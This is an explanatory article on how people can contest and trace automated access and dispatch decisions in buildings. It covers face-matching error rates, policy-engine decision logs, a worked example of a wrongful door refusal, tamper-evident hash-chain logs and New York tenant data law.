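# Contestability and Traceability of AI Decisions in Building Access and Operations

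## How buildings make automated decisions about people

A system that makes decisions about people is contestable if they can dispute a decision and get a review that can change it. It is traceable if someone can later establish what the outcome was, which inputs and which rule produced it, and who was responsible. Most writing on contestability and traceability concerns loans, welfare payments, hiring and the removal of social media posts, but software also makes decisions in offices, blocks of flats, shops and stadiums. It unlocks doors, sets temperatures, sends lifts and calls out guards, often before anyone has looked at the individual case.

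The decision subject is the person the system makes a decision about, such as a tenant, worker, visitor or shopper. Decision subjects often have no account with the system and don't know which company supplied it. The operator is the organisation that runs the system in the building, such as a landlord or retailer. The vendor that supplies the system is usually a separate firm.

Automated systems in buildings make access decisions, which admit, refuse, remove or ban a person. They also make dispatch decisions, which send or withhold a service, a machine or a person, such as a lift, cooling, a guard or a repair crew. Not all of these systems use artificial intelligence. A badge reader that checks a number against a list is decades-old automation, but it can turn a person away as finally as a face-matching camera can.

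### From credential to door

An access decision has four steps. A person presents a credential, the system identifies whose it is, a rule determines whether that person may pass, and a lock or a guard enforces the result.

An executive at Alcatraz, which sells face authentication for doors, wrote SecurityInfoWatch's *How AI Has Transformed Traditional Access Control Security Implementations* (2025). The article sorts credentials into something you have (a badge), something you know (a PIN) and something you are (a biometric, such as a face). To identify someone by badge or PIN, the system looks up a number in a list. Identifying someone by face takes more work because no two photographs of the same face are identical.

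The US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) divides facial recognition into three parts. A detector finds the face in the image, then crops and shrinks it, sometimes to only 112 by 112 pixels. A feature extractor, today a neural network, turns the pixels into a set of numbers called a template. This takes from a tenth of a second to several seconds on a server, and the faster algorithms can run on a chip inside the camera or door unit. A comparator takes two templates and returns a similarity score, often scaled from 0 to 1. If the score is above the match threshold, the system treats the two faces as the same person. Somebody has to choose that threshold, and raising it keeps out more strangers but also more of the people who are allowed in.

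After identifying someone, an access system needs a permission rule to decide whether they may come in. The rule typically specifies a person, a door and a set of hours. For example, a cleaner might reach an office at 5.40 in the morning with a valid badge. The reader recognises the badge, but the rule allows entry only from 6.00, so the light turns red. The cleaner would see the same red light if the badge had expired, if the reader had misread it, or if an administrator had deleted the wrong name the night before.

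Newer products are supposed to consider more than a timetable. SecurityInfoWatch lists the user's GPS location, their usual routes through the building, and how long they linger near sensitive doors. This is a vendor's account and gives no figures on how well the systems work. If it is accurate, a cleaner who could read a timetable and argue with it would struggle to dispute a finding that this morning's walk was unusual.

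Shops and stadiums often have no lock for the system to control, so it alerts staff, who can then turn the person away.

### One face against one record, or against many

A camera at a door can be used for verification or identification. In verification, known as 1:1 matching, a person claims an identity, for example by tapping a badge, and the system compares their live face with the one record for that badge. In identification, known as 1:N matching, the person makes no claim, and the system searches a whole database for a similar face. The US standards institute NIST (2019) evaluates algorithms for the two tasks separately.

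Searches also differ in whether the operator expects to find the person in the database, so the same technical error harms different people in different settings. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7* (Grother, Hom and colleagues, 2021), a NIST study of face matching at airports, contrasts an office, where the person at the door should be in the database, with a casino looking out for compulsive gamblers, where the person should not be. The casino's database is a watchlist, a set of people whose arrival triggers an alert.

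| Set-up | A false match | A missed match |
|---|---|---|
| Verification (badge plus face) | Somebody gets in on another person's badge | The badge holder stays outside |
| Search of people entitled to enter | A stranger gets in under another name | An entitled person stays outside |
| Search of a watchlist | Staff stop a person who is not on the list | A listed person walks in unnoticed |

The chance of a false match also grows with the size of the database. Suppose a stranger has a chance *f* of wrongly matching any one stored face. If the comparisons were independent, which is only roughly true, the chance of wrongly matching at least one of *N* faces would be 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, or about *N* × *f* while that product is small. With *f* at one in a million, a search of 10,000 faces would wrongly match about 1% of strangers. An operator can lower that rate by raising the match threshold,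 but the system will then miss more true matches.

Grother and colleagues measured how gallery size affects the rate of missed matches. They searched galleries of 420 travellers, about a planeload, and of 42,000, closer to the number at a whole airport checkpoint. In both, they set the threshold so that only one search in 3,333 returned a match for somebody who was not in the gallery. The miss rate was often three times as high in the larger gallery, though still below 1% for some algorithms. The algorithms date from 2018 to early 2021, so current ones probably do better.

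Even with newer algorithms, most watchlist alerts can be wrong when few visitors are on the list. If a shop has 10,000 visitors a day and its system wrongly matches one innocent visitor in 3,333, it will produce about three false alerts a day. If one person on the list also comes in each day and is correctly matched, about three in four alerts will concern the wrong person, even though the system correctly passes 99.97% of innocent visitors.

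Headline accuracy figures for face recognition also come from easier conditions than those at a shop entrance. According to the National Academies, the leading algorithms of 2023 found the right entry in 99.9% of searches of a mugshot database of 12 million people. Those photographs were posed and mostly well lit. Accuracy falls sharply without a cooperative subject and a standard set-up.

### Decisions that send things and people

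Dispatch decisions get less attention than face matching but are probably far more common. A heating and cooling controller compares a room's temperature with a target and adjusts fans, valves and compressors to close the gap. A lift dispatcher assigns each call to a car, usually to shorten waits or save energy. An alarm system uses sensor readings or camera images to decide whether to send a guard, the police or a fire crew. A repair system sorts tenants' reports and machine faults into work orders and gives each a priority that determines how long it waits.

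Automated decisions in buildings often harm people by causing something not to happen, and the person affected may never learn that a decision was made. When a Colorado utility locked some households' thermostats on a hot day in 2022, the residents could at least look at the device on the wall. An office worker in a stuffy room cannot easily tell whether a fan is broken or has been deliberately set to save energy.

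### What the two words mean, and what explanation adds

Engineers used the term "traceability" long before it was applied to decisions about people. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a paper on accountability in software that AI agents help to write, collects the standard definitions. The software standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 defines traceability as how far one can establish links between items, such as a requirement and the resulting component. Closer to what a building needs is a NIST security principle that it should be possible to trace a security-relevant action to the entity on whose behalf it is taken. The paper argues that such links do not show whether an action was justified. For example, a perfect log can show that a guard went to the fourth floor because camera 12 raised an alert under rule 7, but not whether rule 7 is sensible.

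Explainability is a third property, the ability to give an understandable account of why a system produced an output. A system can easily have one of the three properties and lack another. A door system that logs every event to the millisecond is traceable, but it is not contestable if a tenant stuck outside has nobody to call. A vendor may explain clearly how its face matching works but keep no data from a given evening, so the decisions made then cannot be traced. A receptionist with a staff list and the authority to open the gate can correct a refusal without anyone explaining the similarity score.

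*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) distinguishes contesting a decision from having it explained by the channels available: people need information, but also a way to request an intervention and possibly a correction. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) define contestability more narrowly, as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. They require the information to be good enough to trigger a review, but not necessarily to overturn the decision. This lower standard suits buildings because a tenant with a lease and a photo ID has shown a serious possibility of error, whatever the camera's score was.

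Huang and Grote also distinguish contesting a decision from recourse, which means advice on how to get a better result next time. Telling someone who was refused entry to "take off your hat and try again" is an example of recourse. It assumes that the refusal was justified and expects the person to adjust. Someone who contests the refusal argues that it was wrong when it happened.

How much do explanations help with that? Less than one might hope. A popular type is the counterfactual explanation, which names a change that would have flipped the outcome. At a door it might read: with a similarity score 0.02 higher, you would have got in. That is true and gives the person nothing to argue with. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, make the point formally, by distinguishing three decisions about the same person:

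- the actual decision, which is "yes" if the model's estimate from the stored data, p̂(x̃), exceeds a threshold τ
- the epistemically correct decision, which is "yes" if the true probability given the true data, p(x), exceeds τ
- the normatively correct decision, which is "yes" if the person really has the property in question, *y* = 1

At an office door, *y* would be whether this person is the employee, though a similarity score is not a probability, so this example fits only loosely. The paper proves that three common explanation methods, even when combined with sound human intuitions, can show only that the model makes an error somewhere near the person's case. Almost every model does, so this is weak grounds for reversing a particular decision.

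They name three kinds of evidence that can be strong enough. The stored data may be wrong, and correcting it would change the result. There may be overruling evidence that the model never used, like the drafts and handwritten notes with which a student answers a charge of cheating. Or other models, built by the same process and equally credible, may give a different result for this person. At a door, overruling evidence is usually the easiest to get, such as an identity card or a colleague who comes down to vouch for the person. Nobody will run several models at a turnstile, but a reviewer with the two photographs could do something similar the next day.

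### Who questions the decision

*Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021), a workshop paper that draws on Australian administrative law, distinguishes two ways of contesting an algorithm. Expert users can explore a model, question it and feed back corrections to improve its performance, while people affected by a decision can appeal against it. A control-room guard who dismisses a bad alert and an engineer who doubts a temperature reading are expert users. The shopper at the entrance is affected by the decision, and still needs a way to appeal even if the guard gets a better screen.

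The Houston school district used a statistical system to rate teachers and ended some of their contracts based on the scores. The company behind the system treated its code and method as trade secrets, so the teachers could not check the scores. Twelve teachers and their union sued and won on the ground that they had no meaningful way to challenge the terminations.

Lyons and colleagues draw on administrative law for a list of questions about any appeal system: who has standing, how people hear of the decision, what reasons they get, who reviews it and what the reviewer can order. They also ask whether an algorithm that carries out the review will simply reach the same decision. A second scan at a door probably will if the camera compares the same face with the same bad photograph.

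*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021), by the same three researchers, examines what organisations think contestability requires, using 65 submissions to the Australian government about its proposed AI ethics principles. The submissions came mostly from academics and companies, so this is not a survey of the public, but the questions they raised apply well to buildings.

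The first question was what people can contest. The government had proposed "the use or output of the algorithm" for decisions that affect a person. Many submitters wanted people to be able to contest the design, the training data, the decision rules and the part that human staff play as well. Submitters widely supported limiting the right to decisions with a significant impact, but they did not agree on what "significant" means or who decides it. Significance is hard to judge in buildings. One slow lift is trivial to most people, but a daily delay may not be trivial to someone who cannot use the stairs.

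Submissions favoured allowing group actions and letting representatives contest decisions on a person's behalf. The information commissioner of the state of Victoria would also have included people whom an algorithm might affect in future. In a building, those able to contest a decision could include a tenants' association or a visitor who has never signed anything. Several submissions said that whoever has the power to fix the problem or compensate for it should answer the challenge. In practice this often means an internal review by the operator, which can reverse its own decision fastest. Adobe objected that such a duty could be a heavy burden on small businesses. This concern could apply to a corner shop with a rented face-matching camera.

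Lyons and colleagues warn that individual appeals can leave a faulty system in place. For four years, Australia's "robo-debt" scheme matched welfare records to tax returns and sent people automated debt notices. A tribunal overturned some of the debts on grounds that applied to the whole system, but the system kept running. The government conceded that the scheme was unlawful only after a class action. A person whom staff stop by mistake also can't tell from their own case whether the error is part of a pattern. Grother and colleagues found that many face recognition algorithms gave more false matches for women and for people of certain nationalities, often East Asian.

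### A framework for building contestability in

*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) is the most systematic attempt to turn all this into design guidance. It draws on a review of the academic literature to propose five features that a contestable system should have and six practices for the people who develop and run it. The features follow, with illustrations from buildings.

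| Feature | Mainly for | In a building, for instance |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour | Everyone affected | A heating controller that cannot let a flat drop below a minimum temperature |
| Interactive control over automated decisions | Staff | A button at the desk that opens the gate |
| Explanations of system behaviour | Decision subjects | A message that names the rule behind a refusal |
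| Human review and intervention requests | Decision subjects and their representatives | A phone number that reaches someone who can lift a ban |
| Tools for scrutiny | Decision subjects and outside bodies | Published counts of false alerts |

Traceability is part of the third feature. Alfrink and colleagues want operators to be able to reproduce an individual decision. This requires version control and a record of the model, inputs and rules used at the time.

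The six practices follow the life of a system. Before development starts, its makers assess likely harms and write contestability into the acceptance criteria. They then let affected people argue over the design, an approach termed "agonistic" in the framework because it treats conflict as legitimate and useful. Quality checks take place during development and again after launch. User training and third-party oversight continue throughout. A landlord who buys a finished product can influence the early stages only through the choice of vendor and the contract terms.

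The framework rests on 19 academic sources, many of them without empirical validation, and it had not been validated in practice when it was published. It was developed with public services in mind and assumes that human intervention is not especially urgent, so it excludes cases such as the shared control of a self-driving car. This assumption matters a great deal for building access, because intervention at a locked entrance is more urgent than in public services, though less urgent than in a self-driving car.

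### Four grounds of dispute

What might a person actually say is wrong? Huang and Grote give the example of Aisha, whose bank's automated system turns down her mortgage because her debts look too high for her income. The cause could be a clerical slip, an outdated figure or a wrong formula. Freiesleben and colleagues add public records that belong to somebody else of the same name. And where a human has the final say, as Huang and Grote note, that human can misuse a perfectly good prediction. Put into terms that fit a building, these come to four grounds:

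1. Wrong person: a store camera matches a shopper to a stranger's photograph on the watchlist.
2. Wrong data: a tenant's key fob stops working because news of the renewed lease never reached the door system.
3. Wrong rule: the lift stops serving an upper floor at seven, although a wheelchair user works there until nine.
4. A sound output wrongly acted on: the camera correctly reports a listed man, and the guard removes the customer standing next to him.

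Something like the fourth happened to a shopper who was ejected from a Sainsbury's supermarket in London. The third can arise even when the technology works as intended. Madison Square Garden, for example, recognised lawyers and kept them out because their firms were suing it. Better face matching would not have helped the shopper or the lawyers.

Each ground requires different evidence and a different person to act on it. Comparing two photographs may settle a case of mistaken identity. Stale data has to be corrected at its source, or the same refusal will recur. A guard can let the wheelchair user up once but probably cannot change the lift schedule. Like the cleaner with the red light, the decision subject usually doesn't know at the outset which ground applies.

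### What is particular to buildings

Parking enforcement in Amsterdam is a useful contrast because it starts with much the same technology. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes how a car with cameras reads number plates and checks them against a national register of parking rights. A driver who has not paid gets five minutes to do so. An inspector then looks at four photographs to check the reading and to see whether the car was, for example, only unloading. If in doubt, the inspector sends a colleague by scooter. A fine goes out only after these checks, and the owner has six weeks to appeal on a website that shows the photographs.

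An automated decision at a door is made in a second or two and takes effect at once, before any human check. A successful appeal six weeks later cannot restore a missed shift or hospital visit. Unlike parking fines, decisions in buildings therefore need a fallback, which is another way to get the same access or service, and an override, which lets a person replace the automated decision on the spot. Human review, in which somebody with the evidence and authority to change the decision reconsiders it, still matters for bans and repeated refusals.

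The decision subject is also physically present, perhaps in front of colleagues or a queue, so an error is more humiliating than a rejected web form. But it is easier to fix, because the person is the best evidence of their own identity and staff at the desk can check it immediately.

Responsibility is harder to assign. Even in Amsterdam, a private company runs the scanning, the municipal tax office sends the fine, and a national register holds the parking rights. In an office tower, the landlord may own the doors while a managing agent keeps the tenant list, a contractor staffs the desk, a vendor hosts the face matching, and a monitoring centre in another city takes the alarms. Each can truthfully say it only did its part. Under the test from the Australian submissions, responsibility depends on who has the power to fix the problem, which is probably the managing agent for an outdated lease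 record and the landlord for a bad rule.

Safety can be a reason both for and against opening a gate or responding to an alarm. Desk staff who open the gate for anyone with a plausible story will eventually let in a violent former partner, but if they never accept such a story, they will leave a resident outside on a freezing night. Sending a fire crew to burnt toast wastes an hour, and someone can die if a person has learned to ignore the alarm.

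## What the record of an access decision must contain

Door systems commonly keep a log so that security staff can see who went where and when, but settling a dispute takes more information. A widely used US security control, reproduced in Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, lists six things that an audit record must establish: the type of event, when it occurred, where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of any people or objects involved. The entry "access denied, 18:42, ninth floor, reader 2, badge 30577" covers all six but does not show why access was denied.

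A decision record is the stored data that lets someone reconstruct one decision, so it must include the reason for the decision as well as the outcome. According to *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), a reconstruction has to recover the "artifacts, configurations, and decisions" behind a system's behaviour. At a door with face matching, the artifacts include the photographs and the matching model. The configurations are the match threshold and the permission rules. The decisions include those of the people who set the threshold and rules, and of the guard who acted on the result.

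### What each field lets a reviewer test

| Field | What a reviewer can test with it |
|---|---|
| Time | Which permissions and rules were in force |
| Door and reader | Whether the person had permission for this door, and whether the same reader turned others away |
| Credential or live image | Whether the system had the right person |
| Stored photograph used for comparison | Whether an old, poor or mislabelled photograph caused the result |
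| Match score and match threshold | How close the result was, and whether somebody had moved the threshold |
| Model version | Whether the same images produce the same score again |
| Permission data at that moment | Whether the system relied on outdated facts |
| Rule and rule version | Whether the system applied the rule correctly, and whether the rule is reasonable |
| Watchlist entry, its creator and the reason for it | Whether the person belongs on the list |
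| Output | Whether the result follows from the fields above |
| Human action | Whether staff acted on the output correctly, and towards the right person |
| Override, with a name and a reason | Who replaced the automated decision, and on what authority |

Permission data is the easiest of these to overlook because the operator already has it in a database. But databases change, so the record must contain the permissions as they stood when the decision was made. Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020) argue in *Contestable Black Boxes* that examining a contested decision requires both its inputs and the "state of the world" at the time. Their example is Lufthansa, whose pricing algorithm raised fares by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. The airline cleared itself with the German competition regulator by showing that its cheaper seats had sold out and that each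 price tier was in line with previous years. Checking this requires a history of prices and sales, because current fares don't show either.

The record must also identify the model version so that the decision can be reproduced. *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) calls for reproducible decisions, as Alfrink and colleagues do, and for records that include the parameters of trained models. A landlord who rents face matching from a vendor's cloud service needs the vendor's cooperation to do this. If the vendor replaces the model in November, nobody can rerun an October comparison unless the contract obliges the vendor to keep the old version. Reruns also have limits. Landau and colleagues point out that a probabilistic tool makes a certain percentage of errors even when everything works as intended. A rerun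 would repeat such an error exactly.

A shopper flagged by a watchlist alert may say "that isn't me", which a reviewer can test by comparing the live image with the photograph on the list. But if the shopper says "that is me, but I never stole anything", the photographs don't help, and the reviewer has to know who added the entry, when, and on what evidence. A shop that stores only the photograph and the word "theft" can settle the first dispute but not the second.

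*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) treats automated decision-making as a process with human and technical parts, running from a system's conception to its use, consequences and investigation. The fields on human action take more effort to record than the rest, because software can log a match score automatically, but somebody has to type in why the guard approached one customer and not another. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) calls these passive and active measures. Guards write active entries afterwards, sometimes knowing that a complaint is coming, so a reviewer should probably give these entries less weight than an automatic timestamp.

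Even a full record of one evening does not show why the threshold was set at 0.80. *Outlining Traceability* (Kroll, 2021) argues that traceability requires establishing how a system was created and for what purpose, as well as how it worked. Chappidi and colleagues distinguish records from a system, such as its logs, from records about it, such as test results, risk assessments and staff training manuals. Operators need to write the records about a system only once per version. Each decision record can then include the version numbers, so that a reviewer can find the document that justifies the threshold.

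### How a policy engine logs the rule

A policy engine can fill in the rule fields automatically. It is a program that holds an organisation's access rules and checks requests against them, such as a person's request to open a particular door. Many published examples concern websites and business software, and a given door system may well use something simpler, but the same logic applies.

*Decision Logs*, the documentation for one such engine, Open Policy Agent, gives a sample entry for a request to read an employee's salary. The entry contains a decision identifier, the revision of the rule set, the path of the rule the engine evaluated, the input, the result, the address the request came from, and a timestamp. An investigator can use the revision to load the same rules, then feed in the same input and check whether the result matches. This works only if the rules relied on nothing outside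 the logged input, which is another reason to record the permission data.

A rule set may contain hundreds of rules, so it helps to know which one was decisive. The engine for Cedar, a language for writing such rules, returns a list of "determining policies" with each decision. Each rule either permits or forbids. A forbid rule that matches the request overrides all permit rules, and if no rule matches, the engine refuses by default and returns an empty list.

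Many refusals at doors probably happen because no rule permits entry. For example, an operator might have the rule "permit contractors to enter until their permission ends". Once a contractor's permission has ended, that rule no longer applies and no other rule permits entry, so the engine refuses without recording a rule as the reason. The operator could add a second rule, "forbid contractors whose permission has ended". The same people would get in, but the log would contain the reason for each of these refusals.

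A default refusal can also hide a fault. If a permit rule produces an error, perhaps because a date is missing, Cedar ignores that rule and the person stays outside. Cedar reports the rule's identifier in its diagnostics, and the decision record should include these diagnostics. Otherwise a reviewer can't distinguish a contractor who had no permission from one whose permission the software failed to evaluate.

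The policy engine covers only part of an access decision. The face matcher and the guard's desk keep their own logs, so the record needs an identifier that links them. *Debugging authorization decisions*, from the documentation for Cerbos, another policy engine, describes how every response includes an identifier that can be used to find the matching log entry. If the door showed this identifier when it refused someone, the person could quote it in a complaint.

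### A refusal at 18:42

Consider an invented case. An electrician is rewiring the ninth floor of an office tower, where readers check a badge and then the holder's face. On Wednesday 14 October 2026 the electrician leaves at 18:10 to fetch a part. At 18:42 the electrician comes back and the door stays shut. After a complaint the next morning, a reviewer at the managing agent opens this record:

| Field | Entry |
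|---|---|
| Record number | 48213 |
| Time | 14 October 2026, 18:42:07 |
| Door | Ninth floor, reader 2 |
| Credential and live image | Badge 30577; image stored |
| Comparison photograph | Taken at the badge office, 2 March 2026 |
| Match score and threshold | 0.91; threshold 0.80 |
| Model version | Face matcher 4.2 |
| Permission data | Ends 14 October 2026, 18:00; last update from contractor database on 9 October |
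| Rule | C-7, version 3: forbid contractors whose permission has ended |
| Watchlist entry | None |
| Output | Refuse; reason code "permission ended" |
| Human action | Guard 14 spoke to the electrician at 18:44 and kept the door shut |
| Override | None |

The reason code is a short standard label for the rule or condition that produced the decision. Here it points to the permission as the cause, but the reviewer still has to rule out the other explanations.

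The score is well above the threshold, but a stranger can occasionally score highly too, so the reviewer also looks at the two photographs. Both show the electrician, so the system identified the right person. The rule is reasonable, since few people would object to keeping out contractors whose jobs have finished. The engine applied it correctly to the stored end time, and the guard followed the output.

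The electrician has an email from the managing agent, dated 12 October, that extends the job to 30 October. The door system last received an update on 9 October, so it was still using the old end time. Because the dispute is about this data, not the electrician's identity, a new photograph or a lower match threshold would not help. The electrician will be locked out again tomorrow unless somebody updates the permission.

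If the record left out the permission data, the reviewer would have to rely on the contractor database, which may have been updated by then to show an end date of 30 October. The reviewer would see a valid permission next to a refusal for an expired one. A claim that the decision used wrong data could not be tested, because the reviewer could not tell whether the date was wrong at 18:42 or the engine misread a correct one.

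If the record also lacks the live image, the electrician can no longer contest the decision on the ground of wrong person, because the score of 0.91 shows only that the software found two faces similar. That is harmless here, since the electrician agrees about who was at the door. It would matter a great deal if someone who looked similar had tried the badge while the electrician was at home. Without the two fields, the reviewer can still examine the rule and the guard's conduct, but neither was the problem.

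### Detecting later edits

A complete record is of little use if someone has altered it. The operator usually keeps the log and is often the party whose conduct is in dispute, so the other party has good reason to ask for evidence beyond the operator's word that the log is unaltered.

A common safeguard is a hash chain. A hash function, *H*, turns data of any length into a value of fixed length, in such a way that a small change to the data gives a different value. For each new record, the system calculates a value from that record and the value before it:

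*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1), record *i*)

Real hash functions take too long to compute by hand, but a toy version shows the mechanism. Each record is its time followed by 1 for an admission or 0 for a refusal, so the refusal at 18:42 becomes 18420. The function *H* multiplies the previous value by 7, adds the record, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0.

| Record | Original value | Value if record 2 becomes 18421 |
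|---|---|---|
| 1: admitted at 18:39 (18391) | 7 × 0 + 18391 = 18391, so **391** | **391** |
| 2: refused at 18:42 (18420) | 7 × 391 + 18420 = 21157, so **157** | 7 × 391 + 18421 = 21158, so **158** |
| 3: admitted at 18:45 (18451) | 7 × 157 + 18451 = 19550, so **550** | 7 × 158 + 18451 = 19557, so **557** |

If someone later changes the refusal to an admission and alters nothing else, an auditor who recalculates the chain gets 158 for the second record, where the log has 157. If that person also replaces 157 with 158, the mismatch moves to the third record, where the auditor gets 557 and the log has 550.

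But an editor who controls the whole log can replace that value too, recalculating everything after the change so that the new chain is consistent. To detect this, someone outside the operator's control has to hold a copy of the latest value. If a tenants' association received the number 550 that evening and the chain now ends in 557, the association can tell that the log was rewritten. It needs only the number, so it learns nothing about anyone's movements.

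A determined cheat could easily defeat the toy function by finding another alteration that also ends in 550. Cryptographic hash values are so long that this search is impractical.

The protection a logging scheme gives depends on whom its designers assume to be dishonest. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) considers a machine that an attacker captures. Its method prevents the attacker from reading entries made before the capture, and from changing or destroying them undetected. This would suit an honest landlord whose door controller gets hacked. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that nobody trusts the party that keeps the log, which is closer to the position of a tenant in a dispute with that landlord.

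In Crosby and Wallach's scheme, the logger signs and publishes a new value after every event. Auditors, at least one of whom must be honest, repeatedly demand proof that the latest value is consistent with earlier ones. They stress that if the logger knows nobody will check a new entry, it can tamper with that entry undetected. An operator who publishes a value only once a day could therefore alter that day's entries before publishing it.

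Checking a plain chain is also slow, because the auditor has to go through every record between two published values. Crosby and Wallach use a tree instead. The logger combines the hashes of records in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one value remains at the top. To prove that a record belongs to the log, the logger supplies that record and one neighbouring hash from each level, about 27 hashes for 80 million records. Their prototype needed a 3 KB proof for a log of that size, where a chain might need 800 MB. A reviewer can check a single refusal this way without reading everyone else's records.

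None of these schemes can prove that an entry was true when the system wrote it. If a door reader's clock is an hour slow, or a guard writes "aggressive" about a polite visitor, the chain will preserve the error. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious source could insert garbage into their log. The log will also lack any event that nobody entered, such as a guard waving someone away before they reach the door reader. To assess an event like that, a reviewer needs evidence from elsewhere, perhaps a witness or a photograph on the visitor's phone.

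### A standard for AI logs

ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, is an international standard close to completion. In its 2025 draft, a log entry typically has a timestamp, a source identifier, an event code, the data itself and perhaps a severity level. Entries can also record manual overrides. The draft calls for organisations to explain how accurate their timestamps are and what the system does when its log memory is full. The second point is relevant to door controllers.

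It also names "user redress" among the possible aims of logging. However, the organisation chooses which events to log mainly by risk, and it assesses that risk itself. An operator who sees tailgating as the main danger and wrongful refusals as a minor nuisance could log a lot about tailgating and little about refusals. The draft's provisions on access to logs address AI providers, third parties and "AI users", which it defines as organisations or entities that use AI products, so a visitor at the door is probably a third party. The standard concerns only AI systems, so it probably would not cover a plain badge reader.

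National standards bodies voted on that draft until February 2026. According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), it had reached the final draft stage by June, while a related European standard, prEN 18229-1, was out for comment. Neither was final then, but DIN, the German standards body, already lists the international text as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). The European standard is meant to support the logging duties in the EU's AI Act and, according to the German engineering association VDE, has special provisions for remote biometric identification.

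### The log as a record of people's movements

The more complete a door log is, the more it reveals about the people who use the door. In a block of flats, it shows when tenants come home, how often they are away and who visits them at night. Aler Tubella and colleagues acknowledge that exhaustive record-keeping can conflict with privacy. Chappidi and colleagues argue that keeping records for accountability can change how an organisation works and extend its surveillance. One of their examples is an employer who monitors how often staff tap their badges to enforce office attendance. Their survey of 100 practitioners found evidence that employees resist record-keeping imposed on them.

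Face images increase the risks of keeping a record. *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition* (Guerrero, 2026) describes a 42-storey Manhattan tower that advertises face recognition as an effortless way for tenants to enter their homes. Campaigners fear that such data could reach immigration authorities or hackers, and one city bill would ban the technology in private residences.

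New York City Council's *Tenant Data Privacy* (2021), usually called the Tenant Data Privacy Act, restricts door logs from electronic entry systems in "class A" multiple dwellings, broadly blocks of flats where people live permanently. It would not cover the electrician's office tower. The law distinguishes reference data, which the system checks people against, from authentication data, which the system collects or generates when somebody asks to enter.

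An owner needs a user's express consent, in writing or through an app, before collecting reference data, and may collect only the minimum necessary. The law gives a closed list of what the system may collect, generate or use:

- the user's name and preferred method of contact
- the flat number and the doors the user may open
- biometric information, if the system works with it
- card or device numbers, passwords and similar login details
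- lease information, including move-in and move-out dates
- the time and method of access, solely for security purposes

The owner and any outside firm that runs the system must destroy authentication data within 90 days unless they anonymise it. They must also remove a tenant's reference data within 90 days of the tenant moving out. Footage from cameras that monitor an entrance but do not open it is not authentication data, so the first deadline does not apply to it.

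The law also limits what owners may do with the data. They may not sell it or use information from the system to harass or evict a tenant, track tenants' relationships with their guests, or follow users by satellite outside the building. They may not restrict a user's hours of entry unless a tenant asks for it, so a landlord could not bar a tenant's cleaner from entering before 6.00. Owners must give tenants a plain-language policy that includes the retention schedule. Tenants can sue under this law only over unlawful sales of data, for either their proven losses or damages of $200 to $1,000 per sale. They keep any other legal claims they have.

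These rules do not fit the decision record perfectly. The closed list has no obvious place for a match score or a reason code, though a court might treat the score as biometric information or read the list as covering only facts about the user. The 90-day rule has exceptions for data needed to detect security incidents or illegal activity, to repair errors in the system, or to comply with another legal obligation, but none for a tenant's complaint about a refusal. If the complaint suggests a malfunction, the repair exception may apply, and a lawsuit may create a separate duty to preserve evidence. A user can ask the owner to keep reference data for longer, but that provision does not mention authentication data, which would contain the evidence of a refusal.

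A law or contract could close this gap by requiring a short retention period and a hold on disputed records. The system would delete each record on schedule unless somebody disputed the decision, in which case the operator would keep that record and any closely related ones until the case ended. In the electrician's case, the operator would keep the records of the refusal and of the successful entry that morning, which shows that the badge worked, but not records of colleagues' movements. The deadline for filing a dispute has to come before the scheduled deletion, because a person with 90 days to complain could otherwise find that the images were deleted after 30.

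Operators can also keep less data about admissions than about refusals. Suppose a tower has 10,000 admissions and 50 refusals a day. The admissions contain nearly all the information about people's habits, while most disputes will concern the refusals. Keeping full records of refusals for 90 days and minimal records of admissions for a week or two would preserve most of the useful evidence, but the operator would know less about a break-in discovered a month later. A New York State Senate bill, *S. 10635*, would instead let owners record entries but not departures, and keep a photograph of each access event for security purposes. They would have to destroy or anonymise the data within 90 days and give tenants proof of this on request.

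A tamper-evident log can still allow deletion. Removing a record would break a chain built from the records themselves, so the system first hashes each record separately and builds the chain from those hashes. After 90 days it deletes the record but keeps the hash, and the chain can still be verified. Each record should also include random digits, which the system deletes along with it. Without them, somebody could guess that a particular tenant came home at 23:15 and test the guess against the stored hash. Crosby and Wallach's tree also supports agreed deletion, with proof that the logger removed nothing it should have kept, such as a record under a hold.

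The operator could also give the person a copy of the record straight away. Partnership on AI's *Requirement 9*, which concerns risk scores in criminal courts, calls for an unalterable audit trail that defendants, their lawyers and judges can see. At a door, the copy could be a message with the time, the reason code, the record number and the latest value of the hash chain. The person would then hold evidence that the operator can't rewrite, and the operator could delete its own copy sooner if no complaint followed.

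If the record no longer exists, Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest rerunning the decision under observation, which can still reveal some violations. The electrician could present the badge again while a technician watches. This would expose a faulty reader or a bad photograph, but not an end date that someone had since corrected, so for disputes about data the hold has to come first. The hold also has to reach the vendor, whose servers may store the live image and delete it on a separate schedule.

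## Tracing commands to heating, cooling and lifts

A door system makes a separate decision each time somebody presents a badge, so a complaint about a refusal can usually be traced to one record. But heating and cooling systems adjust equipment all day, and several programs and people may command the same fan within an hour. If an office worker complains at 17:30 that the fourth floor is stuffy, somebody has to work out which program or person issued the command the fan is following.

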